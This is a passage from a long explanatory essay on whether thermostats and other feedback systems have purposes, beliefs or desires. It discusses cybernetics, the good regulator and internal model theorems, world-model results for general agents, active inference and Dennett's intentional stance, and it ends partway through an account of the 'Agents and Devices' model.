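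The man should jump out of the way of either car, but the example shows at most that the two cars behave alike for a while. A person following a man to return his wallet might also turn whenever he does, and nobody would call that the same purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that further observation would distinguish the two drivers, since one of them will brake. This is a fair answer, although it makes purpose depend on what the car would do in situations that may never arise.

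In his rejoinder, Taylor supplied the account of purpose that he admitted he should have given earlier. Behaviour is purposeful, he said, when it results from a desire for some future outcome and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This pairing of desire and belief is close to the primary reason that Davidson described thirteen years later. On Taylor's account, the human driver has a purpose, but the mechanism has one only if it has desires and beliefs.

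He also noted that although we usually learn about purposes by observing behaviour, the driver knows whom he is chasing without watching where the car goes. This is a good reason to deny that purpose is just a pattern of behaviour. It does not show that the mechanism lacks a purpose, because a thing might have a purpose without being able to know about it.

The dispute began before either side's terminology existed. Taylor pointed out that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry started from the definition that an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. On that definition, too, a thermostat's actions would have a purpose only if it had something that counts as an expectation.

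Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics had mostly objected to the word "teleological" and to treating the object as a black box, ignoring its internal workings. Both sides had more or less taken the concept of feedback for granted. A defender of the control-theoretic account can therefore keep feedback in the account and also examine how the object works inside.

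### Missing goals and too many goals

Israel Scheffler gave defenders a strong reason to do so in 1959. The 1943 definition requires a purposeful object to reach a correlation with some other object or event, but people and animals often pursue things that are not there. A cat may wait beside a hole that the mouse left yesterday. It still seems to be waiting for a mouse, even though no mouse is sending it signals and it will never reach any correlation with the one that left.

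The loop equations avoid the problem of the missing goal because they put the target inside the controller. A thermostat with a broken heater still has a set point of 20 degrees, even if the room never gets above 12. Similarly, something in the cat could specify catching a mouse whether or not there is a mouse. But this solution gives up the original method of studying only inputs and outputs. It also leaves open whether a set point *represents* the outcome, as a desire does, or is merely a part whose position affects the heating.

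Scheffler's other problem is that a single stretch of behaviour can fit several goals. Suppose the cat sits in front of the refrigerator, which contains both milk and liver. It will be equally close to both when the door opens, and its behaviour so far fits either goal. The same problem arises with the thermostat, which brings its own sensor and the objects in the room to 20 °C as well as the room itself.

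We can sometimes find out which outcome a system controls by interfering with it. If someone tapes an ice pack to a thermostat's sensor, the heater will run until the room is stifling. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature of its sensor, and not quite that of the room, which is what the people who live there care about. Interference works less well when two outcomes always go together. If every bowl contains the same two foods, nothing a cat does will reveal which one it wants. People also usually have to guess which outcomes are worth testing.

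### Balls, rivers and hurricanes

Looking at a system's internal mechanism also helps answer the objection that feedback is everywhere. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom. A river reaches the sea from many different springs and flows around a fallen tree. If these are feedback systems, and feedback is enough for agency, then a great many things are agents.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave two marks of goal-directed behaviour, *persistence* (resistance to interference) and *plasticity* (the ability to reach the same end from many starting points). They are close to the two halves of the definition given earlier. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (Simon 1976) lists Nagel among those who tried to analyse goals without referring to goals. Both the ball and the river have persistence and plasticity, and an analysis that counts a ball as goal-directed has probably left something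 out.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball and the river as passive, since their energy comes from gravity or from the hand that pushed the ball. A candle flame can't be excluded on that ground, because it burns its own wax. It also regains its shape after a draught and reaches much the same shape however someone lights it.

Nagel also required the variables to be independent of each other apart from the way the system is organised. The ball fails this test because its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. The heated room passes because the laws of physics would allow the heater to run at full power on a hot day, and only the thermostat prevents it.

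Another test is whether the target is a separate part of the system. Turning the dial changes the thermostat's target and nothing else, but changing where the ball settles requires reshaping or tilting the bowl. This test matches most people's intuitions about the ball and the flame. But some regulation in living bodies may work by balancing opposing processes, without a separate set point, and a biologist might not want to exclude it.

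Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), accept that goal-directedness is everywhere but deny that it amounts to agency. They adopt Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness and explain them by "fields", large structures that surround a smaller thing and direct it. For example, a dung beetle uses polarised light in the sky to walk away from a dung pile in a straight line, and it gets lost when experimenters put a shield over its head. On this view, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because a gravitational field directs it to the bottom.

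Babcock and McShea argue that something is an agent because it contains the structures that direct it. They compare two swimmers who both move away from a beach. A rip current carries the first out while she swims against it. The second swims out to escape noisy children. Her wants, which Babcock and McShea treat as large patterns of activity in her brain, direct the smaller parts that move her arms and legs, so only she moves away from the shore as an agent. A bacterium also directs some of its parts, so it is an agent to a small degree, and a beetle is more of one because it has more levels of internal direction.

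On the feedback-control account, a person rolling dice is not an agent with respect to the outcome, even if she badly wants a six, because her movements determine how the dice land but she has no control over it. Likewise, a football supporter who wants her team to win a distant match is not an agent with respect to the result.

Babcock and McShea's view has some surprising consequences. A hurricane has a degree of agency, because its rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A bacterium has more agency away from food than when it is following a trail of food, since nothing outside is guiding it, although it will eventually starve. Babcock and McShea also say that a beetle has more agency when it cannot see the sky, and they regard this as a virtue of the theory. This is hard to reconcile with the dice example, because although the beetle may have more control over its legs,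 it now depends on luck to get away from the dung pile, like the person hoping for a six.

Babcock and McShea use "control" in a different sense from engineers. Following Skinner, they say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. In that sense the weather controls the heater, because the heater's output changes with it almost degree for degree. In the engineering sense the heater and thermostat control the room, by keeping changes in the weather from affecting its temperature. A theory of agency as control will give very different results depending on which sense it uses. Internal control in Babcock and McShea's sense requires no target and no comparison, which is why the hurricane qualifies. It is unclear whether the thermostat does, because its sensor directs its switch but is not a larger structure surrounding it.

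### Thermostats and language models

Feedback remains central to some current work on agency. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) begins with the limitation that the weather-driven heater also had: nature cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms instead work as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the present situation, and monitor whether the action is working. This description includes decision-making, so it requires more than a thermostat has. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that AI researchers could learn from the evolution of animals. It describes a series of increasingly complex designs for agency on the line leading to humans, who added forms of shared agency that they coordinate through language.

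According to *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned page on Orange Pill Wiki, the second article claims that a thermostat is a simple agent because it works by feedback, but a large language model is not an agent because it only responds to prompts. The article's abstract mentions neither thermostats nor language models, so it is better to judge the comparison on its merits than to rely on Tomasello's authority.

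It is reasonable to say that a model that answers one question and stops isn't using feedback control. It may write an excellent recipe, but it doesn't find out whether the cake rose. Many systems built on language models now do more than this. A model that is fixing a program can run the program's tests, read which ones failed, change the code and run them again. The target is that every test passes, and the failures are the error. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers first train a model to predict text, then adapt it for control by adding tools and software that manages its work. Brains, on the same account, are fundamentally built for feedback control, and prediction is a by-product. The paper describes the join between the model and the surrounding software as a bottleneck, but the system still uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next.

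Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, characterise agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Their definition doesn't mention a target or an error. By the feedback test, though, whether a language model is part of an agent depends on what it is connected to, so the same model could be part of a loop in the morning and answer isolated questions in the afternoon. This is odd if the model is the agent, but less so if the agent is the whole arrangement of model, software and tests. The woman with the electric heater seems different. If she goes for a walk, she stops controlling the temperature, but she is still an agent and may still want a warm room when she gets back.

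## Whether successful control requires beliefs and desires

If a system needed a model of its surroundings to control them well, the thermostat and the woman with the heater would look less different. Every good controller would have something like beliefs, so any system that satisfied the control-theoretic account would also partly satisfy the intentional one. Several mathematical results seem to support this idea, but the word "model" means very different things in them.

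### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must mirror the structure of the system it regulates. They concluded in the abstract that a brain that regulates well for survival must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together fix an outcome. The regulator succeeds to the extent that outcomes vary little, as measured by their entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the weather-driven heater faces cool nights half the time and freezing nights the other half. On freezing nights it always adds 25 degrees, which brings the room to 20 °C. On cool nights it adds either 15 or 17 degrees with equal probability,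 which brings the room to 20 °C or 22 °C. The room is then at 20 °C on three quarters of the nights and 22 °C on the rest, an entropy of about 0.81 bits. If the heater always adds 15 degrees on cool nights, the entropy falls to zero.

The proof generalises this example. If a regulator responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by keeping only the response whose outcome is already more common. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator drops one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this regularity as a model.

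The good regulator theorem uses a very thin notion of a model. Suppose a heater is in a cellar that stays at 12 °C whatever the weather, so that the best policy is to add 8 degrees every night. Its response to each kind of weather is always the same, so it qualifies as a model of the weather, although it carries no information about the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem allows a regulator that does the same thing in every state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) complained that the title and summary of the theorem's original paper were perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a piece of mathematics. Another forum post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, describes the main theorem as correct but trivial.

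The theorem also has little to do with thermostats. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. A thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so it lacks that knowledge. The theorem doesn't involve a target either. If a heater kept the room at 35 °C every night, the temperature would have zero entropy too.

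Wentworth's repair adds an information bottleneck. Roughly, the regulator has to store information in a limited memory before it receives the input that determines how that information will be used. A traveller who already knows her destination can memorise just the directions, but if she will only learn it on the road, she does better to memorise the map. Under suitable conditions, the best regulator with the smallest memory has to build a model. A thermostat faces no such bottleneck because it has only one use for its reading.

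### The internal model principle

The engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stronger result about feedback in 1976. The thermostat with a gain of 50 left the room at 19.7 °C on a cool night. An engineer can remove the remaining gap by making the heater's output, *o*, build up for as long as the room temperature, *p*, is below the set point, *r*:

rate of change of *o* = *k*(*r* − *p*)

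The output now stops changing only when *p* equals *r*. The room settles at exactly 20 °C, with the heater adding 15 degrees on the cool night and 25 on the freezing one. Engineers call this integral control.

The controller works perfectly only if the disturbance stays constant. Suppose the night gets colder by one degree an hour. The output has to rise by one degree an hour to keep up, and it rises only while there is a gap between the room's temperature and the target, so the gap settles at 1/*k*. If *k* is 5 per hour, the room stays 0.2 degrees too cold. To remove that gap, the controller needs a second stage that can keep raising the output when the gap is zero. For a disturbance that rises and falls smoothly every 24 hours, it needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

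Francis and Wonham's internal model principle covers all these cases. It concerns linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. A controller that removes the error completely, and would still do so if the system's properties changed slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Once the error is zero, the controller gets no further correction but still has to produce an output that cancels the disturbance, so it must be able to generate that output by itself.

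This model is more substantial than Conant and Ashby's, but it represents only the kind of disturbance (constant, steadily growing or daily), not its causes. The principle also doesn't apply to a controller that leaves a small error. A thermostat that keeps a room at 19.7 °C, which would satisfy most people, contains no such model.

The integral controller has a state that resembles a belief. Once the room has settled, anyone who knows that the dial is at 20 and the heater is adding 25 degrees can infer that the unheated room would be at −5 °C, even though nothing has measured that temperature. But if the heater is adding 15 degrees, its output falls to 12 whether guests warm the room by 3 degrees or the weather becomes 3 degrees milder, because the controller's state tracks only the total disturbance.

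### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start by assuming an agent that is competent at many tasks. Its environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model approximates these probabilities. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice of such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, where *δ* is its failure rate.

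Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *r* times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *r* times

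When *r* is 2, the first way succeeds with probability 0.38, so an optimal robot presses the blue button. When *r* is 3, the first way succeeds with probability 0.65, so it presses the green one. An observer who sees the robot switch between 2 and 3 learns that the door typically opens about three times in ten. More trials give a more accurate estimate, and a robot that makes mistakes gives a less accurate one. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

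|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For the sticky door, with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth.

The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that even when such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. A simple thermostat is at least as limited, since it pursues one sort of goal and responds only to its current reading.

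Real agents may also be very good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the assumption of a single failure rate. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as they learned to handle deeper goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 1, any suboptimal agent that chooses actions based only on its current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but can't discover an unknown environment.

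*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes finds the second extension odd, because an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. This can happen because the goals concern the real state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This exception matters for thermostats, because the thermostat with an ice pack on its sensor was controlling its own reading.

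A controller with a single goal can still carry some information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is optimal for one reward in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. For example, with ten room temperatures and a choice between heating and not heating, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so knowing the optimal policy rules out all but 1/1,024 of them, which gives 10 bits. A full description of the environment would need 180 separate probabilities.

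From these bits, an observer can learn that heating works better than not heating when the room is at 17 °C, but not how well it works. A thermostat's wiring contains this kind of information, but it seems wrong to call it a belief, because nothing the thermostat senses could change it. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps spinning its wheels after landing on its back has the same limitation.

Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their theorem is good evidence that a highly flexible agent has information about its world, but whether that information works as beliefs do depends on how the agent uses it.

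### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a theorem that covers even the simplest thermostat. They describe an agent by its internal states, the action it takes in each state, and how its sensor readings move it from one state to another. They call a regulator good if there is some set of starting points from which the agent and its environment always stay within acceptable limits.

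Take a heater that warms the room by one degree a minute when it is on and lets it cool by one degree a minute when it is off. It switches off when its sensor reads 21 and on when it reads 19. The acceptable temperatures are 19 to 21, and the system goes round a loop:

| Heater now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
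| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

While the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs also update correctly. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater runs for a minute, the room must then be at 20 or 21. If the reading is 21, the heater switches off, and the observer now attributes to it the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true but vaguer than the reading, which Virgo and colleagues allow because an agent may forget things it does not need.

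Their proof shows that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and acting on them. For each internal state, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it while regulation continues. Because the system never leaves the set of safe combinations, these lists always update consistently with the evidence.

The claim applies even to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it the single unchanging belief that all is well with the door. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They do not offer a measure of how far a model is from trivial, which one would need to decide whether a thermostat is more like the doorstop or the detective.

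The theorem requires the beliefs that an observer attributes to a system to update consistently, but it sets no such condition on the goals. An observer could say the heater's goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C or between 10 and 30 °C, since the room stays within both ranges.

An earlier paper, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), applied a stricter test to both beliefs and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state and has to infer it from evidence, like a doctor treating an infection. An interpretation map assigns each internal state of a machine a set of probabilities for the hidden states. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the probabilities assigned to that state must match those given by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for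 revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The machine's outputs must also be the best ones, given those probabilities, for earning the reward in the decision problem. If a machine passes, Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the decision problem an agent. Their test is whether the interpretation is consistent with the machine's workings, whereas Dennett's intentional stance is judged by whether it improves predictions.

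The beliefs have to be consistent, but not necessarily true. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which its internal states influence a hidden world. Such a machine passes only the belief part of the test, because an agent in their sense also needs outputs. But those outputs only have to be optimal according to the machine's own model, so a machine with consistent beliefs and a goal could count as an agent in their sense and still control nothing in the real world.

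Biehl and Virgo's test also requires exact Bayesian updating, so few animals are likely to pass it. They present it as one example of a definition of agency, and say that not all agents need to be rational or have beliefs and goals.

### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, connects belief and control more closely. It treats a goal as a prediction that the system makes true. The system can reduce a mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its estimate of the world or by acting so that the world fits the prediction. Richens and colleagues note that active inference assumes that agents have world models but does not prove that they must.

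A simple version for a heated room uses one quantity, *F*, which the system tries to make small:

*F* = ½*a*(*p* − *x*)² + ½*b*(*x* − *r*)²

The sensor reads *p*, the system's estimate of the temperature is *x*, and its built-in prediction is *r*. The weights *a* and *b* are how much it trusts the sensor and the prediction. For a given reading, the best estimate is a weighted average:

*x* = (*ap* + *br*)/(*a* + *b*)

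If the reading is 17, the prediction is 20 and the weights are equal, the estimate is 18.5. The system can also reduce *F* by changing the reading, which it does by adjusting the heater:

rate of change of *o* = *a*(*x* − *p*) = (*ab*/(*a* + *b*))(*r* − *p*)

This is the integral controller again, with *ab*/(*a* + *b*) in place of *k*. If *b* is zero, the system registers that the room is cold but does not adjust the heater.

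A commenter in a LessWrong thread on thermostats objected to describing agents as predicting an outcome and then, as if by magic, arriving at it. The commenter argued that the result depends on how the actions respond to the difference between the goal and the perception, not on the goal pulling the perception towards it. The equations support this. If someone reverses the heater's connection so that it adds less heat when the room is cold, the system still predicts 20 °C, but the room keeps getting colder.

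Another participant asked whether a person must first notice the difference and then choose an action, which seemed to require a little person inside the head. The commenter answered by describing an old-fashioned thermostat. A strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and turns on the heating when it touches a contact. The position of the contact is the set point, so the thermostat works without anything having to notice the difference.

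This objection is right about prediction, but it doesn't refute active inference, which includes a rule for action. More seriously, the simple version mixes up wanting and believing. If *b* is 99 times *a*, the estimate in a room at 17 °C is 19.97 °C, so a system that strongly "wants" a warm room also believes that it nearly has one. People can badly want a warm room while knowing that they are cold. Later versions of active inference avoid this problem by comparing plans by how well their expected results match a separate set of preferred outcomes, but these preferences look much more like ordinary desires.

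### What a set point shares with a desire

Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs by their *direction of fit*. Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the detective's record both say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, and the detective should change the record. A desire is like the shopper's list, because the world is supposed to fit it, and a belief is like the detective's record, which is supposed to fit the world.

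By this test, a thermostat's set point resembles a desire. When the dial is at 20 and the sensor reads 17, the thermostat heats the room and leaves the dial alone. The sensor's reading resembles a belief, since it changes to match the room.

But desires also combine with beliefs in reasoning about means. If the woman's heater breaks, she still wants to be warm, so she can put on a jumper, light the stove or go next door. The same desire leads to different actions when her beliefs about how to get warm change. If the furnace breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling it to turn on. Its wiring plays the part of a belief about means, but the thermostat has no way to change that wiring.

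Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that is more like the woman. Its goal is to repair a faulty machine or tell an engineer about it. It should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, and attempt the repair if an engineer is hard to find. A robot that chooses appropriately between these in many different situations behaves as if it were combining its goal with beliefs about how to achieve it. That is good evidence that it has something like a desire, although a designer could in principle have listed the right action for every case in advance.

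Some thermostats fall in between. They learn how long a house takes to warm up, and start the furnace earlier on cold mornings so that the house reaches 20 °C by seven. The set point and what the thermostat has learned together determine when it acts. But it can still only use the furnace, and on a sunny morning it could not discover that opening the curtains might also warm the room.

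## Whether there is a fact about what a system wants

We have no instrument that detects desires, but we attribute them to people, dogs and perhaps thermostats because this helps us predict what they will do. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behavior this method predicts well.

He called the method the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the materials, assume the clock works as its designer meant it to, and expect it to ring at the time set on the dial. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get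 what it wants. The woman with the electric heater can see the thermometer, so she ought to believe that her room is at 15 °C. People generally want to be comfortable, so we expect her to press the switch, and we don't need to know anything about her brain to predict this.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett considered the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that the stance told us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would not move and picked its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is slightly more useful for lightning. An electrician explained to Dennett that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes falls for a worse one, so the way to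 protect a water pump is to make a better path more obvious.

### What a thermostat's beliefs would be about

Dennett granted for the sake of argument that a thermostat has about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, though even this seemed too generous because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, attached to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about a particular room and boiler only because somebody has connected it to them.

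Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It would also have more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to use for anything else. A device that understands complaints about the cold and shops for fuel could not run a train just because someone had rewired it. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett would then say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it is in. He denied that any one addition turns a mechanism into a believer.

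This is a plausible account of how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another. Someone who doubts that the simple thermostat has beliefs may still ask why making its states more specific would turn them into beliefs.

### McCarthy and Searle

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

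McCarthy conceded that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He found such ascriptions more useful when the upper floor of his house became too hot. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither belief turned out to be false. The controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs and attempts let him separate faults in the system's information from faults in its actions before anyone inspected the parts.

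Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He claimed that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He argued that we talk as if thermostats perceived things because tools extend our purposes, and we naturally describe those purposes as the tools' own.

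Searle also argued that the difference between things with minds and things without them must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise anyone who liked could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

McCarthy replied, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), that he had never credited all machines with beliefs. He thought we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when they best express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, if we tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand that the furnace will turn off. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty sets and single objects, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

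The candle example shows that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is useful, which Searle had not denied. He could reply that the child has understood a good metaphor, but he gave no argument that it is only a metaphor, and admitted that he was simply asserting that thermostats have no beliefs. His worry about observers is more serious, and Dennett had considered a version of it.

### The Martians

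Dennett took the objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians are so much cleverer than we are that they can predict everything we do by tracking subatomic particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on whether an observer needs the stance, then we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

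Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have used other fingers and other words, or a different broker could have made the call, without changing what the market did next. If the Martians don't see that all these movements amount to the same order, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

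He then imagined a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens next in a kitchen. They hear a Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so a Martian with no idea of beliefs or desires would find the human's success baffling.

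On Dennett's view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it succeeds. This answers Searle's hurricane example, because crediting a hurricane with a mind does not improve predictions of its path. It would not satisfy Searle, who thought that having a mind depends on the causal powers of the brain, not on how well anyone can predict the behavior of whatever has it.

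Dennett also accepted that the stance sometimes gives no answer. If people deceive themselves, there may be "no fact of the matter" about exactly what they believe and want, and two interpretations may fit equally well. But he thought this would make little practical difference with anything as complicated as a human being. McCarthy had compared the problem to breaking a code. A very short coded message may have two sensible solutions, but a longer one almost never does. By this comparison, a thermostat is simple enough that more than one interpretation may fit it.

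### Steiner's blocked vents

Steiner was less confident that there is a single solution, even for people. His argument on LessWrong began with a thermostat that has one sensor, one set point and one switch for the furnace. In an ordinary house, we can predict its behaviour by saying it wants the house at the set point. But if someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does not try to unblock them. It now behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm.

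Steiner denied that the thermostat really wants either of these. He thought its wants belong to our model of it, and that anyone who keeps asking about them after learning all the physical facts has confused the model with the object. We can improve the model to cover blocked vents and other changes, but each improvement makes it more mechanical. Eventually we say that the thermostat wants to increase its output when the voltage from the sensor is lower than the voltage set by the dial, and by then we might as well stop talking about wants and use physics.

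He then made the same argument about himself:

| Circumstances the model has to cover | Model of the thermostat | Model of Steiner |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ones | It wants the whole house at the set point | In the environment of our ancestors, he wants fresh fruit and vegetables |
| Some unfamiliar ones | With the vents blocked, it wants only the ground floor at the set point | With Doritos available, he wants things that taste good |
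| Drastic changes | It increases its output when one voltage is below another | With heroin in his brain, he does what anatomy and chemistry predict |

Steiner concluded that no row of such a table is uniquely correct. A computer that assumes he is an agent and tries to infer his values therefore has no single set of values to find.

In the discussion that followed, he accepted that people want things in the ordinary sense, but he distinguished this from "Wanting" with a capital letter. Wanting would require a unique, privileged rule that takes someone's physical state and returns what that person wants, and he thought no such rule exists. The commenter answered that discussing what AI we should build already presupposes some notion of wanting.

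### No wants, or imprecise ones?

The blocked vents do not show that all descriptions of the thermostat are equally good. The claim that it wants the whole house warm led to a false prediction. The claim that it keeps its sensor at the set point, which already accounted for the ice pack, also accounts for the blocked vents. Blocking the vents only revealed which variable the thermostat had been controlling all along. Steiner's description in terms of voltages no longer mentions the house, but it is still a description of control because it contains a target and a comparison.

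The same may be true of the Doritos. If the ancestors in Steiner's example ate fruit because they liked the taste, they already wanted things that tasted good, and "wants fresh fruit" was an adequate summary in a world without crisps. Steiner rejected this reading, partly because the description in terms of taste also fails when we add heroin. But heroin changes the person, not just their surroundings. Dennett pointed out that we would have to use physics to predict the behaviour of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, but this doesn't show that there was never a fact about when the clock was set to ring.

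Steiner's argument is stronger when someone has several motives that usually favour the same action. A woman who cooks good meals might do so for the taste, for her health or because her mother did, and may never have had to choose between these. Perhaps nothing in her behaviour or brain settles how much taste she would give up for a little more health. In that case her wants are imprecise, but she still has some, since it would not be sensible to interpret her as wanting to eat something inedible.

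McCarthy suggested that a system has a particular belief if all the reasonably good interpretations of the system agree that it does. The same rule would work for wants. By this rule, the woman wants food that tastes good and keeps her healthy, although there is no exact rate at which she would trade taste for health.

An AI that maximises a utility function would need that rate. It might also create circumstances that no human has faced, in which interpretations that have always agreed would no longer agree. More evidence from ordinary life would not help us choose between them, so the comparison with a long coded message fails here. Steiner therefore had good reason to doubt that a computer could infer a single utility function from people's behaviour, but much weaker reason to deny that people are agents, since an agent need not have exact wants.

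### Agents and devices

Dennett did not say how to measure whether the intentional stance predicts something better than a mechanical description. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate it. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and assume that it usually chooses the best action for reaching that goal. We can describe any system in both ways. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent:

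P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

*M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

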